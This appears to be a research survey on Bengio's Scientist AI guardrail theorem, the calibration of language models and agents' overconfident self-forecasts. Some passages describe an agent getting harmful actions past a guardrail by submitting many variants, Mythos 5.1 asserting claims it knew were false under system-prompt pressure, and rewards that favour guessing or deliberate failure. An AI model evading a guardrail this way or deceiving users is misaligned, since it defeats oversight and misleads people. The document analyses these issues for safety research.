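Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. They then bound the chance that training produces such a predictor. The argument sorts all possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss and uses two quantities:

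- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts from random settings.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

At every step $t$ of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof takes one line. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over bands is too. For example, if at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

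These figures are invented, since the authors say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The inequality would hold even for a training process that always produced dangerous predictors. $C_{\text{bad}}$ would then be at least $1/R_{\text{shell}}$, so the bound would be 1 or more. The case for safety therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

For $R_{\text{shell}}$, the reason is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns, while the guardrail wrongly approves every turn. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a neural network's errors often have a common cause. For example, a tendency to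 underrate slow psychological harm could produce all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the network can vary in the directions that produce the relevant errors with little effect on its loss.

For $C_{\text{bad}}$, the reason is consequence-invariance. If training gives no reward for causing $H$, it can favour dangerous predictors only through some feature that they happen to have. This is a plausible conjecture. The proposed test of the theory is to search narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

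### Assumptions and limits

The argument for an accurate and safe system needs all of the following:

- At least one correct causal model of the world has prior weight, and the mechanisms that will govern future events already operate in the past.
- The data are informative, and nobody has selected them to make the posterior harmful.
- The Predictor understands factual statements as people mean them, even on topics where its data contain only people's claims.
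- Training approaches $P_n$ on the questions that people will ask in use.
- Training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors.
- The guardrail would be good enough if it used $P_n$ itself.

The last condition does not follow from the threshold on single answers. If each of 1,000 releases raised the log-odds of harm by 0.005, each would pass a threshold of 0.01. But if the increases added up, the total would be 5 and the odds of harm would grow about 150-fold.

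The theorem about dangerous predictors applies at every stage of training, but the claims about accuracy hold only in the limit. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to $P_n$ as computing power grows, and conclude that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For example, the share of questions where it gives a probability below 5% although $P_n$ is above 10% shrinks towards zero, but they don't say how fast. The result also concerns typical questions, so the Predictor could still make bad errors on unusual ones.

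The definition of danger also limits the result, because it measures harm by $P_n$ rather than by what actually happens. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, $P_n$ may rate it as unlikely, and a predictor that also rates it as unlikely will count as safe. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

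Outside critics have questioned whether such a predictor could learn enough about the world. The blog post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, written about an earlier version of the design, argues that identifying the correct causal model from data requires either causal assumptions or experiments. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before their effects. The 2026 design also learns from records of other people's experiments. But when two causal theories fit the data equally well, the predictor can favour one only on the basis of its prior, and the theories may give different predictions about whether a new action is harmful.

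The post's other objection is that a predictor's answers could be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an agent to do the job. The guardrail is meant to stop such answers, so the strength of this objection depends on how well the guardrail estimates harm. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), a summary of an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports further concerns that the approach may be less sound in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter.

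### Whether approximation brings calibration back

A cautious bound can still hold when a neural network's estimate replaces the exact posterior. In the database example, suppose the network gives the moderate theory a posterior of 2% instead of 16%, and nearly all the rest to the mild theory. The average estimate of harm falls from 2.5% to about 1.2%. The independent-data bound falls from 10% to 1%, because the mild theory now has the largest product. But the set with a cut-off of 0.004 still contains the moderate theory, so the changing-data bound stays at 10%.

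In general, if the network never understates the true theory's posterior by more than a factor of $k$, the guarantee for changing data survives as long as

$$\alpha < \frac{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}{k}$$

The developer must accept extra caution in return. With $k = 10$ and 95% confidence, the cut-off in the example must be below 0.0005. If the network's estimates are about right, the set then includes the severe theory, and the bound rises to 40%.

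This requirement is weaker than calibration, since it allows large errors and restricts them in only one direction. But the developer still has to know $k$. The network must also report each theory's estimate of harm correctly, because any error there carries over into the bound. And it must find the theories that predict serious harm. If its search misses both the moderate and the severe theory, the bound in the example is 1% whatever the cut-off.

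The 2026 design has the same gap in a simpler form. Bengio and colleagues show that a guardrail can use $Q$ in place of $P_n$ if it leaves a margin for the difference between them. If the threshold for the probability of harm is 1% and the error is at most 0.5 percentage points, the guardrail should allow only actions that $Q$ rates below 0.5%. If the error could be 2 points, it could allow nothing. The rule's safety therefore depends on knowing the error, which no one can measure directly because $P_n$ is too hard to compute. A developer can instead compare the probabilities the network outputs with how often harm follows, which is a test of calibration.

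An agent that searches for a guardrail's errors makes the problem worse. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions, and its errors on different versions of an action are independent. An agent that submits 100 versions of a harmful action has a 63% chance of having at least one approved. The average error is a poor guide to the guardrail's error on the versions that such an agent will find. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves open how to correct for errors in a learned estimate of harm and how to stop an agent from exploiting them.

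Bengio gave a partial answer in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026. He said a guardrail facing a fully adversarial agent is hopeless, because neural networks always make mistakes. His plan is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that developers can keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail is uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are. He doesn't think this estimate needs a hard guarantee, because the mathematical argument depends on dangerous predictors being extremely rare.

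That reply works for hidden goals but not for unintentional errors, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the network is both wrong and overconfident, neither the margin nor withholding an answer will help. The first versions will have even less theoretical support. Bengio expects an early prototype not to meet all the conditions of the proofs, and according to the interview's summary, adapting an existing language model, which is one of LawZero's plans, loses the guarantees. *AI Safety* (2026) sensibly recommends that developers combine the Predictor's risk estimates with independent checks and operational controls.

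### Imprecise probabilities

An agent can also be cautious by using imprecise probabilities, which represent its belief by a range, or more generally a set of probability distributions, instead of a single probability. A common rule is to choose the action with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. Suppose the earlier agent, which gains 1 from success and loses 4 from failure, puts the chance of success between 70% and 95%. Its worst-case expected utility from trying is −0.5, so it leaves the task alone. If the range is 85% to 95%, the worst case is +0.25 and it makes the attempt. The set $\mathcal{I}^\alpha$ works in much the same way, and the data and the cut-off determine which distributions it contains.

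New evidence can widen a range of probabilities. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and a coin whose bias is completely unknown, and learns only that both landed the same way. The probability that the fair coin landed heads now equals the other coin's unknown chance of heads, so the agent's range widens from exactly 50% to anything between 0% and 100%. Such widening is one reason an agent with imprecise probabilities may prefer not to learn.

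The harder problem is choosing how wide the ranges should be. A range from 0% to 100% always contains the truth but blocks every risky action, and a narrow range may miss the truth. To justify a width in between, a developer needs evidence that the real frequency usually falls inside the agent's stated ranges, including for dangerous actions. Statistical bounds from audits can supply some of that evidence, as can conformal prediction, which builds sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate. Both depend on test cases that resemble real use.

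## Whether language models give calibrated probabilities

Bengio's plan for guardrails relies on a network that can estimate how reliable its own answers are. Researchers have tested this ability in language models mostly on questions with known answers that the model answers in a single response. Some models do well when testers read the probabilities they compute, but many do badly when asked how sure they are. Much of the difference comes from what each stage of training rewards.

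### Three ways to obtain a probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, an analyst can compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Free-form answers are harder to assess because a model may word the same answer in several ways. If it gives 40% to "Paris" and 35% to "The city is Paris", neither figure is its probability that the answer is Paris. The analyst can instead show the model its answer, ask whether that answer is true, and use the probability of the token "True".

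A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works even with commercial models whose developers hide the token probabilities. But the number is text that the model has learned to write, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

The analyst can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The result depends on how much randomness the analyst allows in the model's answers. With none, agreement is always 100%. A model that has learned a popular misconception may also repeat it every time, so high agreement does not show that the answer is true.

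The methods can give very different figures. Suppose an analyst asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, and the model reasons before each answer. It answers 1912 six times and 1913 four times, and each time it adds that it is 90% sure. The token probability of the final answer is about 99% in every run, because the year already appears in the reasoning. The model's confidence in 1912 is therefore 99% by token probability, 90% by its own statement, or 60% by the share of runs that gave that answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that their model typically settled on an answer while reasoning, which inflated the token probabilities of the answer that followed.

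It also matters when a model makes its estimate, because an agent deciding whether to attempt something needs to estimate its chance of success before it starts. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, proposes scoring the estimates a model makes before it answers against its success rate over repeated attempts at the same question.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

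Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found their probabilities poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions if the questions were in the right format. When models judged whether their own free-form answers were true, the probability they gave to "True" was also informative. The team also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These estimates rose, as they should, when the model received a relevant document or a hint, but they were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

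OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that later training can undo good calibration. Its diagrams, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compare the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. The model was well calibrated before this stage and clearly less so after it. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, describe the same pattern as common. In their tests on three families of small open models, the versions trained as assistants were stronger than the base versions (those with pretraining only), but more overconfident and less well calibrated.

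### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that "rain" comes next in 70% of similar passages and the model gives it probability $q$. The expected loss is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

if the model's remaining probability all goes to the one other word that occurs. This is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. At $q = 0.9$ it is 0.76, so overconfidence makes the loss worse.

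Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to whole texts. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some cut-off. Let $p(A)$ be the share of real texts that belong to $A$, and $\hat p(A)$ the share of the model's own output that does. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all probabilities again add up to 1. At $s=1$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes at the rate

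$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

If the model puts 80% of its probability on $A$ but only 70% of real texts are in $A$, lowering those probabilities slightly will reduce the loss. A model trained to a minimum of the loss should therefore have little miscalibration of this kind, as long as it is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The condition is weaker than an ECE of zero, because it compares only two totals at a single cut-off.

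This kind of calibration also depends on how often claims appear in text, not on whether they are true. If 70% of the passages on some topic repeat a mistake, a model that fits them well will give the mistake a probability of 70%. Calibration in this sense can even require false statements, as Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their result concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering from a fixed list and otherwise writing "I don't know", but its output would no longer match the distribution of real text.

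All of this is consistent with calibrated confidence in an answer. If a model guesses someone's birthday and gives the guess a 1 in 365 chance of being right, the guess is probably wrong, but the model is not overconfident.

Good token probabilities don't ensure good stated probabilities either. In Damani and colleagues' main test, the base model answered 39.7% of questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 93%. Next-token training rewards a model for writing "95% sure" where people tend to write it, whether or not the model is right 95% of the time.

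### Why later training can reward guessing

Developers then train the model further, usually with rewards based on human preferences or on whether an answer is correct. Neither reward is necessarily a proper scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model maximises its expected reward by guessing, however small $p$ is.

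Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. A model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty, so developers who compete on these benchmarks have a reason to prefer the guesser. Adding a few special tests for false statements would not change that, in their view, and they propose changing the mainstream benchmarks instead. Each question would announce a confidence target $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining when

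$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which means } p > t.$$

At a target of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is 9 points. The agent in the earlier example gains 1 from success and loses 4 from failure, so its target is in effect 80%.

A single target tests only whether the model's confidence is on the correct side of that target. A tester could narrow down the probability the model acts on by repeating each question with targets of 50%, 60% and so on. This probability may differ from the one the model states.

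The argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right doesn't by itself push the model's stated probability up or down. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which discusses the argument, suggests two other possible causes of overconfidence. Rewards learned from human preferences may favour answers that sound confident whether or not they are correct, and fine-tuning often concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Both are plausible, but the paper's general account doesn't establish how much each contributes.

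Developers can sometimes repair a model's calibration without knowing any correct answers. Kong and colleagues use a weaker but calibrated model as a reference. In their example, the strong model gives an event a 10% chance in half of all cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. The reference always gives 50%. If the reference is calibrated, the event must happen half the time, so the strong model's forecasts are too low on average. The smallest correction that brings their average to 50% raises them to 20% and 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the real frequencies in the two halves are, as long as they average 50%.

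Using base models as references for their assistant versions, the method cut the assistants' expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 40% on common benchmarks. It depends on the reference being calibrated or close to it, and checking this still requires some cases with known answers. It also makes no correction when both models' forecasts could be calibrated at once.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

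Damani and colleagues change the reward itself. Their model reasons, gives an answer and then states a probability $q$ that the answer is correct. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The model gets 1 for a correct answer stated with certainty, −1 for a wrong answer stated with certainty, and 0 for any answer to which it gives no chance. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

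$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated probability $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Failing on purpose and predicting failure gets a perfect Brier score but earns 0 here, less than the expected reward for an honest attempt with any chance of success.

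Not every proper scoring rule would work. With the logarithmic rule in place of the Brier term, an honest answer earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

on average. At $p = 0.5$ this is about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% earns 0. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance. The Brier term avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

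The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The table gives results on test questions of the same kind.

| Training and source of the probability | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
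|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated number | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated number | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Reward with Brier term, stated number | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got the same scores it would have got by stating 100% confidence every time. It was wrong on 37% of questions, its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, and its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Its token probabilities did separate them fairly well, so the model had useful information about its own reliability that was missing from its stated confidence.

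The table also qualifies the common claim that this kind of training damages calibration. The ECE rose on other kinds of question, but on these it fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already far too high.

The Brier term reduced the ECE to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of that improvement came from matching the model's average confidence to its average accuracy. A model that was correct 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.235, not far from the trained model's 0.21. The trained model's AUROC of 0.69 also shows that its stated probabilities separate correct from incorrect answers moderately well. On mathematics problems, adding the Brier term reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The best result came from a version first trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. A separate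 classifier did nearly as well on HotpotQA, but it requires a second large model.

### Error rates, abstention and calibration in recent models

Reports on leading models usually include how often a model is wrong and how often it declines to answer. Both figures are useful, but neither measures calibration.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, gives a net score equal to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% right and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of questions and gave no answer or a partial one on about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Carbon's "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, was 11%. These figures imply that Carbon answered fewer questions correctly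 than Fable, about 59%, but guessed far less often and was wrong on only 5%.

The test doesn't record probabilities, so it can't show whether a model is calibrated. Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions where its answer was simply right or wrong, and Fable on about 76%. Carbon would have been overconfident if it had put 99% on each of those answers, and Fable would have been calibrated if it had put 76% on each. A high hallucination rate doesn't prove overconfidence either. A wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong if the aim is the best net score.

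The developers' own reports have the same gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 (on a scale from −1 to 1) on the public AA-Omniscience questions, about the same as its predecessor. Mythos 5.1 abstained less, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The grading recorded only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

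OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports tests on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones much less often. In simulated ChatGPT use, it also concealed uncertainty about 10% less often. This last result is the most relevant to calibration, but it concerns the wording of answers and does not compare stated probabilities with success rates.

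*ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, makes that comparison, though for somewhat older models. It tests 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, repeating each question three times and requiring a probability with every answer. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, had the worst score, 0.367.

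Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the nearly unknowable facts, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence in their guesses, although they were right much more often. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues present the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy and discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. The same constant strategy would have given the volunteer 0.208. The two scores are almost equal, yet the volunteer's stated probabilities improved on the constant by 0.10 and the model's by only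 0.04.

Calibration errors are much worse on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. On its leaderboard as of August 2025, they ranged from 34 to 89 percentage points, and the best model answered only about 25% of the questions correctly. These models are now old, and the test exaggerates overconfidence because the organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 80% probability to each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On a test made up of those 200, it would be 80% confident and get every question wrong. Models that weren't used to select the questions are also affected if they tend to make the same mistakes.

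In the newest study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.714 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts of which open mathematical conjectures it could resolve.

### From correct answers to probabilities of harm

A guardrail requires the probability that an action will cause harm, whereas these tests concern the probability that an answer matches an answer key. The results are somewhat encouraging because they show that a model can have information about its own errors and that a suitable reward can make its stated probabilities more accurate. But both findings come from questions where failure is common and a grader can identify it immediately.

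Harm from a single action is usually rare, so even an ECE of 0.03 could be far too large for a guardrail with a threshold of 1%. The Brier term in the reward does little to correct errors in such small probabilities. Stating 0.1% when the real chance is 1% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, while stating 50% when the real chance is 70% raises it by 0.04, about 500 times as much. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty for the larger error is only about six times that for the smaller one. The logarithmic rule backfired for question answering because the model chose the answer whose probability it stated. A guardrail that only rates other agents' actions doesn't choose what it rates, so its developers could train it with the logarithmic rule. They would still need many actions with known outcomes, including harmful ones.

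Pretraining is no substitute for those outcomes, because it fits a model's probabilities to how often people write about harm after a given kind of action, and people write about disasters more readily than about uneventful days. A model's stated probability also will not always match what it has worked out. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert false claims when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) called for them, even after it had identified them as false in its reasoning. The prompt given to a guardrail could likewise change the probability it reports.

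Testing small probabilities also takes far more cases than these benchmarks contain. *ConfidenceBench*, for example, has 200 questions. Among 200 actions each given a 0.5% chance of causing harm, a tester should expect one harmful result if the rating is right and two if the real rate is 1%. A tester couldn't reliably distinguish those two rates from so few cases.

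## Whether AI agents can predict their own success

Tests with one graded answer per question leave out most of what an agent does. An agent may edit files, run commands and read web pages for hours, and it needs to estimate the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, ideally before it starts. Since late 2025, researchers have asked agents for such forecasts, mostly on programming tasks, where automatic tests show whether the result works. Most of the agents gave forecasts far above their actual success rates.

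### Forecasts before an attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on models released in 2024 and 2025. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task in a single attempt, warned it that failure would have serious consequences, and separately had it write the code. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model that could reason first might have solved the task before giving its forecast.

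Every Llama, GPT and Claude model in the test overestimated its success rate. Most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). In the Claude family, the more capable models were less overconfident and tended to tell the tasks apart better. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so greater capability did not reliably bring better forecasts.

### Nine contracts

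In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row, each to solve one Python task. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned \$1 and a wrong one cost \$1. The model could see earlier offers, solutions and results, and its instructions told it to treat any accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence.

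Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts that are each either solvable or unsolvable can come in $2^9 = 512$ orders, and every model went through all 512 sequences. (For two models released later, the researchers swapped out the tasks that no longer fitted.) Half the contracts were solvable, so accepting everything and declining everything both gave an average profit of zero. Perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents per contract. In general, a model that accepts a share $t$ of the solvable contracts and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones earns

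$$\frac{t - f}{2}$$

dollars per contract on average.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had become much more selective and was accepting about half of the offers. Its profit had risen, although its AUROC had not. A stricter cut-off can raise profit without improving AUROC. For example, a hypothetical model that accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones earns 2.5 cents per contract. If it keeps the same ranking of tasks but sets a stricter cut-off, it might accept 65% and 35%, and earn 15 cents.

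The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make more money. But no model fully corrected its forecasts. After eight contracts, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%.

### Rational choices from inflated probabilities

Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the models' decisions made sense given the probabilities they had stated. An agent that maximises expected utility should accept a contract whenever its stated probability is above some threshold. The researchers grouped the decisions by the model's running profit $w$, which could range from −8 to 8 dollars, and within each group fitted the threshold $p_T(w)$ that best separated accepted from declined contracts. These thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions.

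The thresholds also imply a utility function. At the threshold, the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where $u(w)$ is the utility of having profit $w$. Fixing $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ determines the remaining values one after another. Suppose a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 70%. Then $0.7 + 0.3\,u(-1) = 0$, so $u(-1)$ is about −2.3, and losing a dollar hurts more than twice as much as winning one helps. An agent that cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50%. All the models turned out to be risk averse at every level of profit, although most were less so once they had lost more than two dollars.

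All the utility functions also rose with profit, which Barkan and colleagues count as further evidence of rationality. It is weaker than it looks. Rearranging the equation gives

$$u(w+1)-u(w) = \frac{1-p_T(w)}{p_T(w)}\,\bigl[u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr]$$

so utility rises with profit for any thresholds strictly between 0% and 100%. The real evidence is that a threshold fits the decisions at all. Even this has alternative explanations, since each model wrote its probability and its decision in the same reply and could make one match the other. A very low threshold would also fit any model that accepted nearly everything. And the equation treats each contract as the last, although the models knew that more were coming. "Approximately rational", the researchers' own description, is about as much as the data support.

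This is still the clearest demonstration that an expected-utility guarantee can hold while the agent does badly. The models were overconfident, like the agent in the earlier example that stated 90% and succeeded 70% of the time. They made sensible choices given their own probabilities but accepted too many losing contracts. A developer who checked only whether their choices followed from their probabilities would find few problems.

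Risk aversion partly hid the overconfidence. A model that overstates every probability by 20 points but requires an estimated 70% chance of success accepts the same contracts as a calibrated model that requires 50%. Risk aversion also explains why Sonnet 3.5 declined so many more contracts after only a small fall in its stated confidence. If most of a model's estimates lie just above a high threshold, lowering them slightly turns most acceptances into refusals. But this caution offsets overconfidence only at particular stakes. If a failure cost \$4, a calibrated agent maximising average profit would require 80%, and the overconfident one would have to require 100% to make the same choices.

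### Forecasts during and after the work

A longer task gives an agent more evidence about how it is doing. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Claude models fix bugs in software projects. The experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and allowed up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the models they would judge the accuracy of these estimates rather than the fixes.

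All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved and slowly on tasks they later failed. Their ability to distinguish the two kinds of task therefore improved at first and later fell below its starting level, though several recovered when they reviewed the finished work. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. The models that reasoned before acting, including GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, predicted their success no better than the others.

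In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Other copies of the model estimated the first copy's chance of success before, during or after the work. The estimating copies could read the code but not run it. Some of the copies that saw the finished work had instructions to search for bugs before giving an estimate.

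| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
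| ECE after, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after, search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Brier score after, search for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Even the best reviews had worse Brier scores than always stating the actual success rate, which would have scored about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. Predictions were also unreliable when the models agreed. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

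For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made after it, even though the forecaster had seen less. With so few tasks, this could be chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 for the forecasts and 0.46 to 0.70 for the reviews. The overconfidence, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

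Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell during the work, whereas those of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models rose. Its average estimate dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% three quarters of the way through, which was below its true success rate. But it dropped by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, and its AUROC at the later checkpoint was 0.52. An agent whose average estimate falls towards the true rate can look well calibrated for a while without helping anyone decide which runs to stop. The two experiments differed in the models, the tasks and whether the agent judged its own run, so they don't settle how confidence usually changes during a task.

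Telling reviewers to search for bugs made every model less overconfident. On one task, a plausible one-line repair failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to search for bugs gave it 25%, having noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work (0.11 and 0.12), so it didn't help tell them apart. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated probabilities to past results, cut the ECE of that model's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with an ECE of 0.30 for its bug-searching reviews. Recalibration can do this by assigning a probability close to 35% to every task, which corrects the average but leaves the estimates just as weak at distinguishing successes from failures.

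For the other two models, the search for bugs lowered estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, as a useful review should. The difference was not statistically significant for either model, and these reviews cost more than twice as much (\$0.52 per task against \$0.23).

### Models released since mid-2026

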